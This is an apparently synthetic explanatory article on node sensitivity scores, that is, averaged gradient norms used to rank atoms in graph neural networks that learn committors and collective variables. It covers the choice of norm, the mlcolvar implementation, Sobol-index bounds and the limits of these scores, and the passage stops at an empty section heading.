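# Gradient-based sensitivity scores for ranking nodes in graph neural networks: what they measure and where they mislead

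## What are graph neural networks, gradients and node attributions?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between pairs of them, called edges. Recommender systems and fraud detectors use GNNs, and so do chemists, whose graphs usually have atoms as nodes. A trained GNN makes a prediction from a whole graph, and its users often want to know which nodes the prediction depends on. An attribution is a number that rates how much the prediction depends on a given node. Several groups in molecular simulation use an attribution called the node sensitivity score, which measures how strongly the output responds, on average over many graphs, to a small change in a node's input.

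### Message passing and pooling

Every node carries a list of numbers, its features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) represents a graph of *n* nodes with *F* features each by two matrices. The first has *n* rows and *F* columns and holds the features. The second records the edges, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In a molecule, the starting features may encode only the chemical element of each atom. The geometry then enters through the distances between atoms.

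The network works in layers. In each layer it computes a message along every edge, combines the messages that arrive at a node, and updates that node's features with the result. This is message passing. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Committors without Descriptors*, use an architecture for atomic systems, SchNet, with this update:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + f\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} m_{ij}\right)$$

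Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the feature list of node *i* after *l* layers, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, $N_i$ is their number, and *f* is a small trainable network. The message $m_{ij}$ depends on the features of neighbour *j* and on the distance between *i* and *j*. Other architectures build or combine the messages differently. A graph attention network, for instance, learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

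For example, suppose the three nodes of a path a–b–c start with the values 1, 0 and 4, each message is the neighbour's value, and *f* leaves its input unchanged. After one layer the nodes hold 1, 2.5 and 4, because b has added the average of its two neighbours' values to its own. After two layers they hold 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The value of a now depends on c through b, even though no edge joins a and c. Each further layer lets a node's value depend on nodes one edge farther away.

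Most of the uses discussed here need one number for the whole graph. Pooling produces it by combining the final node features, commonly as a sum, mean or maximum. In the three-node example, mean pooling gives 5. The order in which the nodes are stored does not affect a sum or a mean, which suits a molecule with interchangeable atoms. Kang and colleagues average the node features and pass the result through a further small network, the readout. In *From Atoms to Dynamics*, Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues (2025) just add up the node values.

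### Gradient, Jacobian and norm

The function $f(u,v) = uv$ equals 12 at $u=4$, $v=3$. Raising $u$ by 0.01 raises the output to 12.03, so the output changes three times as fast as $u$. Raising $v$ by 0.01 instead raises the output to 12.04, a rate of 4. The gradient is the list of these rates, here (3, 4), and it depends on the point where it is computed. At $u=1$, $v=10$ the gradient is (10, 1), so $u$ now has the larger rate, whereas $v$ did at the first point.

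The norm of a list of numbers is its geometric length, the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient (3, 4) has norm $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Among all small steps of a given length, the one along the gradient raises the output most, at a rate of 5 per unit of length. For example, a step of length 0.01 in that direction, from (4, 3) to (4.006, 3.008), raises the output from 12 to about 12.05.

When there are several outputs, each has its own gradient, and stacking them as rows gives a matrix, the Jacobian. Adding a second output $g(u,v)=u+v$ to the example yields

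$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When a function has a single output, its Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient. Inside a GNN, Jacobians describe how one node's features after some layers change with another node's input.

An atom's input is usually its position, given by three coordinates, so the gradient of the output with respect to that position has three components. The norm of the gradient combines them into one number per atom. Computing the gradients for all atoms takes little computation because it requires only one backward pass through the network (backpropagation).

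### Three meanings of "importance"

The "importance" of a node can refer to any of three quantities, and much of the dispute over attribution methods arises because people mean different ones.

- **Sensitivity** is the rate at which the output reacts to a small change in the node.
- **Contribution** is the share of this particular output that is due to the node, relative to some baseline such as an input of all zeros.
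- **Removal effect** is the change in the output when the node disappears or its input becomes zero.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a network that detects cars in photographs. Because the gradient explains a variation in the output rather than its value, sensitivity analysis addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and not the more basic question of what makes it a car at all.

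Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs differently even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. Sensitivity is the relevant measure for deciding where to put the next dollar, which adds more in $x_2$ because its gradient is 10, against 1.05 for $x_1$. But if the investor has put $100,000 into $x_1$ and $1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes $105,000 of the final capital and $x_2$ only $10,000, so $x_1$ ranks first when accounting for the total.

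In that example the removal effect equals the contribution, since withdrawing an investment loses exactly what it would have yielded. Ancona and colleagues prove that the contribution methods they compare all agree with one another, and with removing features one at a time, when the model is linear. To separate all three quantities one needs an interaction between inputs. Let four nodes hold one number each, and let the output be

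$$y = uv + 2w + 10t, \qquad u=4,\; v=3,\; w=4,\; t=0.1,$$

which comes to 12 + 8 + 1 = 21. The baseline is zero for every node.

| Node | Sensitivity | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 3 | 6 | **12** |
| *v* | 4 | 6 | **12** |
| *w* | 2 | **8** | 8 |
| *t* | **10** | 1 | 1 |

Node *t* has the highest sensitivity, although it accounts for hardly any of the output. Node *w* makes the largest contribution but has the lowest sensitivity of the four. Nodes *u* and *v* have the largest removal effects, because setting either to zero makes the whole product zero.

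The contributions in the table follow the convention of splitting the product of *u* and *v* equally between them. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies it by the change in the input, gives the same split. The contributions add up to the full output of 21, whereas the removal effects add up to 33 because they count the product twice, once for *u* and once for *v*.

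All three columns are valid, but readers can mistake one for another, and this happens more easily with gradients than with most attributions. Kakkad and colleagues say that gradient-based explanations of GNNs infer importance from sensitivity, and they object that sensitivity does not accurately reflect importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an extreme example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire rise. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that explanations of a function's sensitivity should be compared separately from explanations of a change in its value.

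Zero is a natural baseline for an investment but not for an atom's position, because an atom at coordinate zero is still present, at an origin that somebody chose. Multiplying an atom's gradient by its position would therefore give a "contribution" that changes when the origin moves. Deleting an atom is possible on a computer but leaves a structure unlike anything in the training data. Sensitivity needs neither a baseline nor a deletion, so it is the easiest of the three to define for a molecule, though it may not be the one a chemist wants.

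### Molecules in motion

A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces on all atoms, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues use steps of half a femtosecond (0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) to simulate small peptides. The resulting trajectory is a long series of snapshots. *Descriptors-free Collective Variables From Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) turns each snapshot into a graph by making every atom a node and drawing an edge between any two atoms closer than a cutoff distance. The trajectory becomes a sequence of graphs with the same atoms, whose positions change and whose edges can appear or vanish as the distances between them cross the cutoff. Because each node represents the same atom in every graph, it makes sense to average a quantity for that atom over the whole sequence.

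Researchers mostly run such simulations to study transitions between long-lived states, such as a protein's folded and unfolded forms. These transitions rarely happen within the time a simulation can cover. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) puts the practical limit of atomic-resolution simulation at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, while the molecular processes it reviews take between a millisecond and several hours. Researchers often add an artificial force to push the system over the barrier between states, then correct the statistics for that force. To do this, they need to know which direction to push.

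The direction comes from a collective variable, a function of the atomic positions that tracks the progress of the process, ideally with very few numbers. Examples are the distance between two ions and the dihedral angle, which measures the twist in a chain of four atoms. If the atoms are numbered 1 to 4 along the chain, the dihedral angle is the angle between the plane through atoms 1, 2 and 3 and the plane through atoms 2, 3 and 4. Turning one end of the chain about the middle bond changes this angle but not the bond lengths.

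Many researchers regard the committor, another function of the positions, as the best single measure of progress between two stable states A and B. The committor of a configuration is the probability that a trajectory starting there reaches B before A. It is 0 in A, 1 in B, and 1/2 at the transition states. The transition region is the set of rarely visited configurations between A and B, where the committor rises steeply from near 0 to near 1.

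The brute-force way to estimate the committor is to start many trajectories from the same configuration with random velocities and count how many end in B. Weare and Dinner give the error of this estimate as $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$ for a committor of *q* and *M* trajectories. At a transition state, 100 trajectories give an uncertainty of 0.05, and each new configuration needs its own set of trajectories. A neural network that has learned the committor gives a value for any configuration immediately. Weare and Dinner review ways of training one without these repeated launches.

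### Why rank atoms?

Intuition about collective variables can fail even for very small molecules. Alanine dipeptide, the standard test molecule of the field, has ten non-hydrogen atoms, and chemists usually describe its shape by two dihedral angles, φ and ψ, which separate its stable states well. In *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) describe how Bolhuis and colleagues computed committors near the top of the barrier on the φ–ψ map. The values should have clustered around 1/2 if φ and ψ captured the transition, but they spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. A cluster at 1/2 appeared only after the researchers included a third dihedral angle, θ.

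One response is to list many candidate variables and use a network to select among them. Mori and colleagues used the sines and cosines of 45 dihedral angles. Weare and Dinner point out that this approach can discover only what is already in the list. A GNN that starts from raw atomic positions doesn't need a list, but its output is no longer expressed in terms of named variables. The network may predict the committor well without showing a chemist which part of the molecule drives the transition. Weare and Dinner consider how to interpret these models an open question in the field.

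Ranking atoms is an attempt to recover some of that lost information. Each node of the graph is one atom, so the node scores can be shown on a picture of the molecule, with the influential atoms highlighted. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues hope to use such rankings to define collective variables that a person can interpret. For example, if four atoms score highly and together define a dihedral angle, that angle becomes a candidate.

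Identifying the relevant angle from atom scores still takes judgement. In Mori and colleagues' numbering, φ involves atoms 5, 7, 9 and 11, and θ involves atoms 6, 7, 8 and 9, so high scores for atoms 7 and 9 alone would fit either angle.

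## How is the node sensitivity score computed?

The node sensitivity score of an atom is the length of the output's gradient with respect to that atom's position, averaged over many snapshots. For node *i* and a set of *n* graphs,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert \frac{\partial z(\mathcal{G}_j)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_j$ is the *j*-th graph, *z* is the network's output for it, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the position of node *i* in that graph. If positions are in ångströms (10⁻¹⁰ m) and an atom has a score of 2, shifting it by 0.01 Å in the direction of greatest effect changes the output by about 0.02, on average over the graphs.

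The computation has five steps:

1. **Forward pass.** Build the graph from a snapshot and run the network to get *z*, keeping the intermediate values of every layer.
2. **Backward pass.** Apply the chain rule from the output back to the coordinates, layer by layer. One such pass gives three derivatives for every atom.
3. **Norm.** Combine each atom's three derivatives into their norm.
4. **Average.** Repeat for all graphs and take each atom's mean norm.
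5. **Division by the maximum.** Divide every score by the largest one.

### A worked example

Take three atoms a, b and c in a plane, and a toy model that uses only the distances between them:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ab}^2 + d_{bc}^2 - d_{ac}^2\right)$$

Moving a changes $d_{ab}$ and $d_{ac}$ but not $d_{bc}$. The gradients of $d_{ab}^2$ and $d_{ac}^2$ with respect to $\mathbf{x}_a$ are $2(\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b)$ and $2(\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_c)$. The gradient at a is half their difference, $\mathbf{x}_c-\mathbf{x}_b$. Similarly, the gradient at c is $\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b$, and the gradient at b is $2\mathbf{x}_b-\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_c$.

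Let b be at the origin in all three graphs. Then the gradient at a is the position of c, and the gradient at c is the position of a.

| Graph | Gradient at a | Gradient at b | Gradient at c | Norms (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 12) | (−5, −12) | (5, 0) | 12, 13, 5 |
| 2 | (0, −12) | (−5, 12) | (5, 0) | 12, 13, 5 |
| 3 | (−12, 0) | (0, −16) | (12, 16) | 12, 16, 20 |

The mean norms are 12 for a, 14 for b and 10 for c. Dividing each by the largest, 14, gives 0.86, 1 and 0.71. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues call these ratios relative sensitivities and use them to compare the atoms of a molecule. The ratios do not depend on the scale of the output, since doubling *z* doubles every score. However, some atom always gets a 1, even if the output hardly responds to any of them, so relative sensitivities do not show whether the output responds more strongly in one molecule or model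 than in another.

Summing the norms instead of averaging them gives 36, 42 and 30. Each sum is three times that node's mean, so the ranking and the relative sensitivities stay the same. This holds whenever every node appears in every graph, which is true of the atoms of a peptide but not of water molecules that drift in and out of range.

### Where the recipe comes from

Ranking inputs by their derivatives is older than graph networks. In 2003 Gevrey and colleagues compared several ways of ranking a neural network's input variables, including one that sums, over the data, the squared derivative of the output with respect to each variable. Image researchers later used gradients to make saliency maps, also called sensitivity maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. In *BayesGrad* (2018), Akita, Nakago and colleagues applied the idea to molecules, scoring each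 atom by the norm of the gradient with respect to its features. They treated this as the plain version of the method and proposed an extension that averages over many versions of the network. In 2019 Baldassarre and Azizpour used the squared gradient norm to explain the predictions of graph networks.

Squaring the norm does not change the ranking when the score comes from a single graph, because the larger of two norms also has the larger square. Averaging a node's score over graphs would make little sense for a collection of different compounds, because atom 7 in one compound does not correspond to atom 7 in another.

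For simulations, in which every snapshot has the same atoms, Zhang and colleagues proposed averaging each atom's score over the snapshots. They reasoned that a collective variable should be more sensitive to the movement of the atoms that matter to it. Kang and colleagues used their formula for a committor network. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues use the same kind of average in their 2025 preprint, published in *Nature Computational Science* in February 2026 as *Learning the committor without collective variables*.

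### Which norm, and when to take it

The order of the three toy atoms depends on easily overlooked details of how the score is computed. In the table below, the L2 norm is the one used so far, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the components.

| Score | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of L2 norms | 12 | 14 | 10 | b, a, c |
| Mean of L1 norms | 12 | 16.7 | 12.7 | b, c, a |
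| Mean of squared L2 norms | 144 | 198 | 150 | b, c, a |
| L2 norm of the mean gradient | 4 | 6.3 | 9.1 | c, b, a |

Squaring the norms gives more weight to graphs with large gradients. Atom c overtakes atom a only because of graph 3, where c's norm is 20. Squaring therefore raises the rank of atoms that matter greatly in a few graphs relative to atoms that matter moderately in all of them.

The L1 norm has a worse problem when the inputs are positions, because it depends on the molecule's orientation. The gradient (12, 16) has an L1 norm of 28. If graph 3 is rotated until this gradient points along an axis, the gradient becomes (20, 0), with an L1 norm of 20. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the atoms or *z*, but the mean L1 norms are now 13.6 for a and 10 for c, so a moves back ahead of c. Rotation doesn't change L2 norms. Inputs that have no direction in space, such as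 the features that encode an atom's element, don't have this problem, and Akita and colleagues allow either norm.

Taking the norm of the mean gradient changes the ranking most. At atom a, the gradients (0, 12) and (0, −12) in graphs 1 and 2 cancel, but only because the two graphs contain the same triangle, flipped over. In a simulation where the molecule tumbles freely, the mean gradient of every atom would drift towards zero. Rotating all snapshots into a common orientation first would avoid this, and any remaining cancellation would mean that the same movement raises the output in some snapshots and lowers it in others. Zhang et al., Kang et al. and Contreras Arredondo et al. take the norm of each gradient before averaging, which needs no alignment.

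### Differentiating the committor or the variable behind it

A committor network usually has two candidates for the output. Kang and colleagues let the network compute an unbounded number *z* and turn it into the committor *q* with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-pz}}, \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i} = p\,q(1-q)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i}$$

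The constant *p* sets the steepness. Within one graph, the factor $p\,q(1-q)$ is the same for all atoms, so *z* and *q* give the same ranking. Across graphs, this factor acts as a weight that is largest at $q=1/2$ and about 25 times smaller at $q=0.99$, so a score based on *q* comes mostly from snapshots near the transition state.

Differentiating *q* instead of *z* can reorder the atoms. Suppose we add a constant to the toy output so that $q=1/2$ for graph 3, and choose *p* so that $q=0.99$ for graphs 1 and 2. The gradients of *z* don't change, so b still ranks first and c last. With the gradients of *q*, c ranks first, and the relative sensitivities are 0.83 for b and 0.63 for a.

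Papers differ in which quantity they differentiate. Kang and colleagues differentiate *z*, while Contreras Arredondo and colleagues differentiate *q*. Akita and colleagues, whose network classifies compounds, take the gradient before the sigmoid because the sigmoid shrinks the gradient and made their results worse.

### Which input to differentiate

*Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model* (2026) scores pairs of atoms instead of using derivatives with respect to position. It takes the absolute derivative of *q* with respect to the distance between two atoms, multiplies it by the range of that distance in the data, and averages over the snapshots. Multiplying by the range lowers the scores of distances that barely vary. For example, a derivative of 2 per ångström for a distance that varies by 0.1 Å gives 0.2, while a derivative of 0.3 per ångström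 for a distance that varies by 5 Å gives 1.5. Without the range, the distance that barely varies would rank first. The usual atom score has no such correction, so an atom can rank highly for a movement that it almost never makes.

Even a score based on position gradients depends on the coordinates used. The training loss of Kang and colleagues contains gradients with respect to mass-scaled coordinates, conventionally the position times the square root of the atom's mass, but their sensitivity score uses plain coordinates. Mass-scaled coordinates would divide each atom's score by the square root of its mass. This would lower oxygen's score by about 13 percent relative to carbon's, and carbon's by a factor of about 3.5 relative to hydrogen's.

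Most importantly, the derivative must account for how an atom's movement changes all its edges. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, the geometry enters only through the edges, as the distance and direction from one atom to another. If a program calculated the distances beforehand and treated them as fixed numbers, the derivative with respect to every position would be zero. The same is true of the toy model above.

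The error would be harder to notice in a model that stores geometry on both nodes and edges. Suppose two atoms lie on a line at $x_1$ and $x_2$, separated by a distance $d=x_2-x_1$, and the output is $x_1+3d$. Moving atom 1 to the right by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the output through the first term and subtracts 0.03 through the second, so the output changes at a rate of −2. The rate for atom 2 is 3, so atom 2 ranks first. Holding *d* fixed by mistake changes the rates to 1 and 0, which puts atom 1 first.

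This matters for the score used by Contreras Arredondo and colleagues, because their formula differentiates *q* with respect to a node's "vector component" rather than its position. They give each node and each edge one scalar and one vector feature, but they don't state in the preprint or its supplement what a node's vector contains, and they offer the code only on request. If the vector is the atom's position and the network recalculates the edges from it, their score matches that of Zhang and colleagues. If the edges enter as separate inputs, the node score omits the effect that moving the atom has on *q* through distances and directions. The preprint gives some support to the second reading, because it applies the same formula separately to edges. Until this is settled, it is safer not to assume that the two groups' atom scores measure the same thing.

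A derivative through the edges still does not account for edges that appear or disappear when two atoms cross the cutoff distance. Zhang and colleagues multiply the distance features by a smooth function that falls to zero at the cutoff, so that a new edge starts with no influence. Otherwise, the output can jump at the cutoff, and the gradient does not include that change.

### The mlcolvar implementation

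The open-source Python library mlcolvar, which trains collective variables for simulations, computes the score with a function called `graph_node_sensitivity`. For each batch of snapshots, the function computes the gradient of the sum of all outputs with respect to atomic positions. Since each output depends only on the positions in its own graph, this gradient splits into one gradient per graph. The function then takes the L2 norm of the gradient for each atom. This also settles the meaning of "modulus" in the papers by Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues, where the formula doesn't specify a norm.

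The function stops after step 3. The mlcolvar documentation describes `avg_sensitivities` as an average over the dataset, but the source code doesn't average over snapshots. It returns a list with one set of norms per snapshot. The first training set in mlcolvar's alanine dipeptide tutorial, *Learning the committor with graph neural networks (GNNs)*, has 10,000 graphs of ten atoms each, so the function would return 10,000 sets of ten norms instead of ten scores. The user has to take the mean over snapshots, for instance with `np.mean(results['avg_sensitivities'], axis=0)`, and then divide by the maximum.

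A second result, `raw_sensitivities`, normally holds the three components of every gradient, which are enough to compute any of the variants in the table above. For truncated graphs, it holds only norms. Kang and colleagues introduced these graphs, which contain only the reacting atoms and nearby solvent atoms, to reduce computation for systems in solution. The function reports each reacting atom separately but gives only the mean and sum of the norms for the solvent atoms. In ordinary graphs, an atom missing from a snapshot gets a zero, which lowers its average.

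The sensitivity function differentiates the model's current output, so the scores refer to *z* or *q* depending on whether the model includes the sigmoid when the function is called. The mlcolvar tutorial switches between the two by removing the sigmoid and putting it back.

### Cost

The alternative to a backward pass is to nudge each coordinate in turn and rerun the network. For the ten heavy atoms of alanine dipeptide, this takes 31 forward passes per snapshot, one for the original structure and one for each of the 30 coordinates. Larger molecules need more. A backward pass takes a small multiple of the compute of one forward pass, regardless of the number of atoms.

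Scoring also takes little computation compared with training. The committor loss of Kang and colleagues contains the gradient with respect to the positions, so training has to differentiate that gradient again to adjust the network's weights. The mlcolvar tutorial recommends at least 2,000 passes over the data for training, whereas scoring takes one. Simulations that apply an artificial force along *z* already compute the same gradient at every time step to distribute the force over the atoms.

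Memory can be a tighter limit than time, since the backward pass needs the stored values of every layer. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues ran 32 parallel copies of a simulated chemical reaction but trained on only four of them for lack of memory. For larger systems, Weare and Dinner describe training a GNN on an easier task, freezing it, and then training only a small output network for the problem at hand. This reduces training work, but the sensitivity score still requires a backward pass through the frozen layers, because the positions enter at the first layer.

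## What does an averaged gradient norm measure?

The node sensitivity score is an average slope, but people who rank atoms usually want to know how much of the output's variation in the data depends on each atom. A theorem from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer model's uncertain inputs affect its output, connects the two quantities, but only in one direction. For committors, a modified version of the score has an exact physical meaning as the atom's share of the reaction rate.

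### Average slope and share of variance

An early method for ranking model inputs, published by Morris in 1991, changes one input at a time by a fixed step and averages the resulting change in output per unit of step. Rises and falls can cancel in this average, so Campolongo and colleagues later used absolute values. In the limit of very small steps, their measure becomes the mean absolute derivative. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, study it together with the mean squared derivative:

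$$\mu_i = \mathrm{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \nu_i = \mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here E is the average over the inputs, and $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ are called derivative-based global sensitivity measures. If a node's input is a single number, its sensitivity score equals $\mu_i$. For an atom with three coordinates, the mean squared gradient norm is the sum of the three coordinates' $\nu_i$ values.

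The usual standard of comparison is the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. One way to compute it is to draw a random set of inputs **x**, redraw only $x_i$ to get **x′**, and compare the outputs:

$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} = \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[(f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{x}'))^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var} f}$$

The index is 0 if the output does not depend on $x_i$, and it never exceeds 1. The indices can add up to more than 1. For $f=(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, each input has a total index of 1 because all of the variance comes from their interaction. The total index resembles the removal effect, but it measures the effect of replacing an input with another plausible value instead of deleting it.

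Estimating Sobol indices takes many runs of the model. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) estimates that using derivatives reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 100.

### A bound that works in one direction

Sobol’ and Kucherenko prove that

$$S_i^{\mathrm{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var} f}$$

if the inputs are independent and uniform on [0, 1] and both *f* and its derivative have finite mean squares. The proof fixes all inputs except $x_i$ and subtracts the average over $x_i$, which leaves a function *u* with mean zero. A classical result, the Poincaré inequality, states that the mean of $u^2$ is at most $1/\pi^2$ times the mean of $(u')^2$. Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into the variance that involves $x_i$ and the right side into $\nu_i/\pi^2$. Dividing by the total variance gives the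 bound.

A function cannot vary much without having a slope somewhere, but it can have steep slopes without varying much if it keeps going up and down. Consider

$$f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(16\pi x_2).$$

The first input carries the output steadily from 0 to 1, while the second adds a ripple of height 0.1 that repeats eight times.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 3.2 |
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 12.6 |
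| Variance supplied | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Upper bound on the index | 1.15 | 14.5 |

Both derivative measures rank $x_2$ first, although it accounts for less than 6 percent of the variance. The bound of 14.5 on its index is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. A large mean squared derivative is therefore not evidence of a large share of the variance.

An input with a small mean squared derivative cannot account for a large share of the output variance. If we add a third input through the term $0.1x_3$, its mean squared derivative is 0.01, and the bound limits its share to 0.011. The true share is 0.009.

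Averaged gradients can also mislead for less artificial functions. Sobol’ and Kucherenko construct one with four inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a total index of 0.289 and the other two have 0.237. The mean squared derivatives are 1.22, 3.26, 1 and 1, so $x_2$ appears more important than the other three together. This happens because one term contains the fifth power of $x_2-\tfrac12$, which is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, conclude that the two rankings are similar only for linear or nearly linear models.

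The bound works well for discarding inputs. In a test function with 20 inputs, Lamboni and colleagues found bounds of at most 0.014 for the ten inputs with almost no influence. But one influential input, with an exponential distribution, had an index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98. By contrast, *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives a function of two normally distributed inputs for which the bound equals the index.

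### Why a low score does not rule out an atom

Atomic positions from a simulation violate the assumptions of the bound. Most snapshots lie in one of two stable states, with very few in between. Suppose a coordinate ranges over 3 Å, with state A in the first ångström, state B in the last, and only 0.1 percent of the snapshots in the middle. The output is 0 in A and 1 in B, and it rises linearly across the middle. This coordinate determines the output completely, so its total index is 1. Yet the mean squared derivative is only 0.001 per Å², since the slope is zero in 99.9 percent of the snapshots. The bound for a uniform input of width 3 Å would limit the index to 0.004, far below its actual value of 1.

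Lamboni and colleagues extend the bound to other distributions by replacing $1/\pi^2$ with a constant that depends on the input:

$$C_i = 4\left(\sup_x \frac{\min(F(x),\,1-F(x))}{\rho(x)}\right)^2$$

Here *F* is the fraction of the data below *x*, $\rho$ is the density of the data at *x*, and sup denotes the largest value over all *x*. In the middle of the two-state example, *F* is 1/2 and $\rho$ is 0.001 per Å, so the constant is a million Å² instead of about 0.9 Å². The corrected bound is 4,000, which is valid but too large to be useful. For some heavy-tailed distributions, no finite constant exists. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points this out and derives bounds from weighted derivatives instead.

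The inputs are not independent either, because bonds hold atoms at nearly fixed distances. For example, a model might output $x_1 + 10(x_3-x_2)$ for three atoms on a line, where atoms 2 and 3 share a bond. Atoms 2 and 3 each score 10, and atom 1 scores 1. But if each atom's position has a standard deviation of 1 Å, and the bond length has a standard deviation of 0.03 Å and varies independently of atom 1's position, the bond length accounts for only about 8 percent of the output's variance. The high scores describe what would happen if one bonded atom moved while the other stayed put, which hardly ever happens.

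### Input spread and units

To measure how much the output varies in the data, we have to multiply the derivative by how far the input moves. The pair score in the previous section does this with the range of each distance. For a normally distributed input with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, Sobol’ and Kucherenko's bound becomes $\sigma_i^2\nu_i/\mathrm{Var} f$. In a linear model with independent inputs, this equals the input's share of the output variance.

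A flood model used by Lamboni and colleagues shows what happens without this factor. The model predicts how far a river rises above a dyke from eight inputs, including river flow in cubic metres per second and several heights in metres. River flow has the largest total index, 0.353, but its mean squared derivative is about 0.0000013, the second smallest of the eight. One extra cubic metre per second barely changes the prediction, but the flow ranges from 500 to 3,000. If the flow were given in thousands of cubic metres per second, its mean squared derivative would be a million times larger and would rank first. Multiplying each $\nu_i$ by its constant $C_i$ removes this dependence on units and ranks river flow first in either case, although the resulting bound of 2.8 is too large to limit the index.

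Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) give the same warning about *NeuralSens*, a software package that ranks a neural network's inputs by their derivatives. Users should normalise the inputs first, or differences in scale may produce misleading results. mlcolvar's function for ordinary descriptors, such as distances and angles, multiplies each derivative by the descriptor's standard deviation unless the data are already standardised. mlcolvar's *Sensitivity analysis* tutorial tells users to keep the standard deviation of the full training set when they score only a subset of the data, such as one stable state. The tutorial also mentions a project that used these scores to reduce about 4,500 descriptors to about 200 before training a new collective variable.

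The mlcolvar function for graphs has no such factor. All positions have the same unit, so the choice of unit does not affect the ranking, unlike in the flood model. But an atom in a rigid ring and an atom at the end of a flexible chain can have the same score, even though the second causes much more of the variation in the output.

Adding a standard deviation to the graph function would not fully solve this. In a molecule that drifts and tumbles, every atom's position varies by roughly the size of the simulation box. Aligning the snapshots removes this motion, but the remaining spread depends on which atoms define the alignment. Even then, the correction would not help in the bonded-atom example, where every atom has the same spread of 1 Å. Scoring interatomic distances works better there because the bond length has a spread of only 0.03 Å, which gives a score of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, below the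 first atom's score of 1.

### Which average to take

Some published scores average absolute derivatives and others average squared ones. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, a successor to the NeuralSens work, object that the existing literature does not justify these averages. They derive a whole family of them, the α-means:

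$$M_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf{x}^{(j)})\right|^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the mean absolute derivative, α = 2 gives the root mean square, and α = ∞ gives the maximum over the data. Each corresponds to a different worst case. If every sample's input can shift by the same small amount, the sum of the absolute changes in output is proportional to the mean, and the square root of the sum of squared changes is proportional to the root mean square. If a fixed total shift is instead divided among the samples, the total change is largest when the whole shift goes to the most sensitive sample, which gives the maximum.

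The choice matters most for an input that has a strong effect in a few samples. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 100(x_2-\tfrac12)$ in one sample out of 10,000 and $x_1$ in the rest. Both inputs then contribute equally to the output's variance.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative (α = 1) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Root mean square (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum (α = ∞) | 1 | 100 |

The mean absolute derivative makes $x_2$ look negligible. An atom that affects the output only at the top of a barrier could receive a low node sensitivity score for the same reason. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend plotting $M_\alpha$ against α, because a steep rise reveals an input that matters in only part of the data.

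Their framework does not single out one value of α, but the variance bound is a reason to use squares. Sobol’ and Kucherenko consider $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ equivalent in practice, except that $\nu_i$ bounds the total index directly. Bounding the total index with $\mu_i$ also requires knowing how large the derivative can get.

### The committor and the reaction rate

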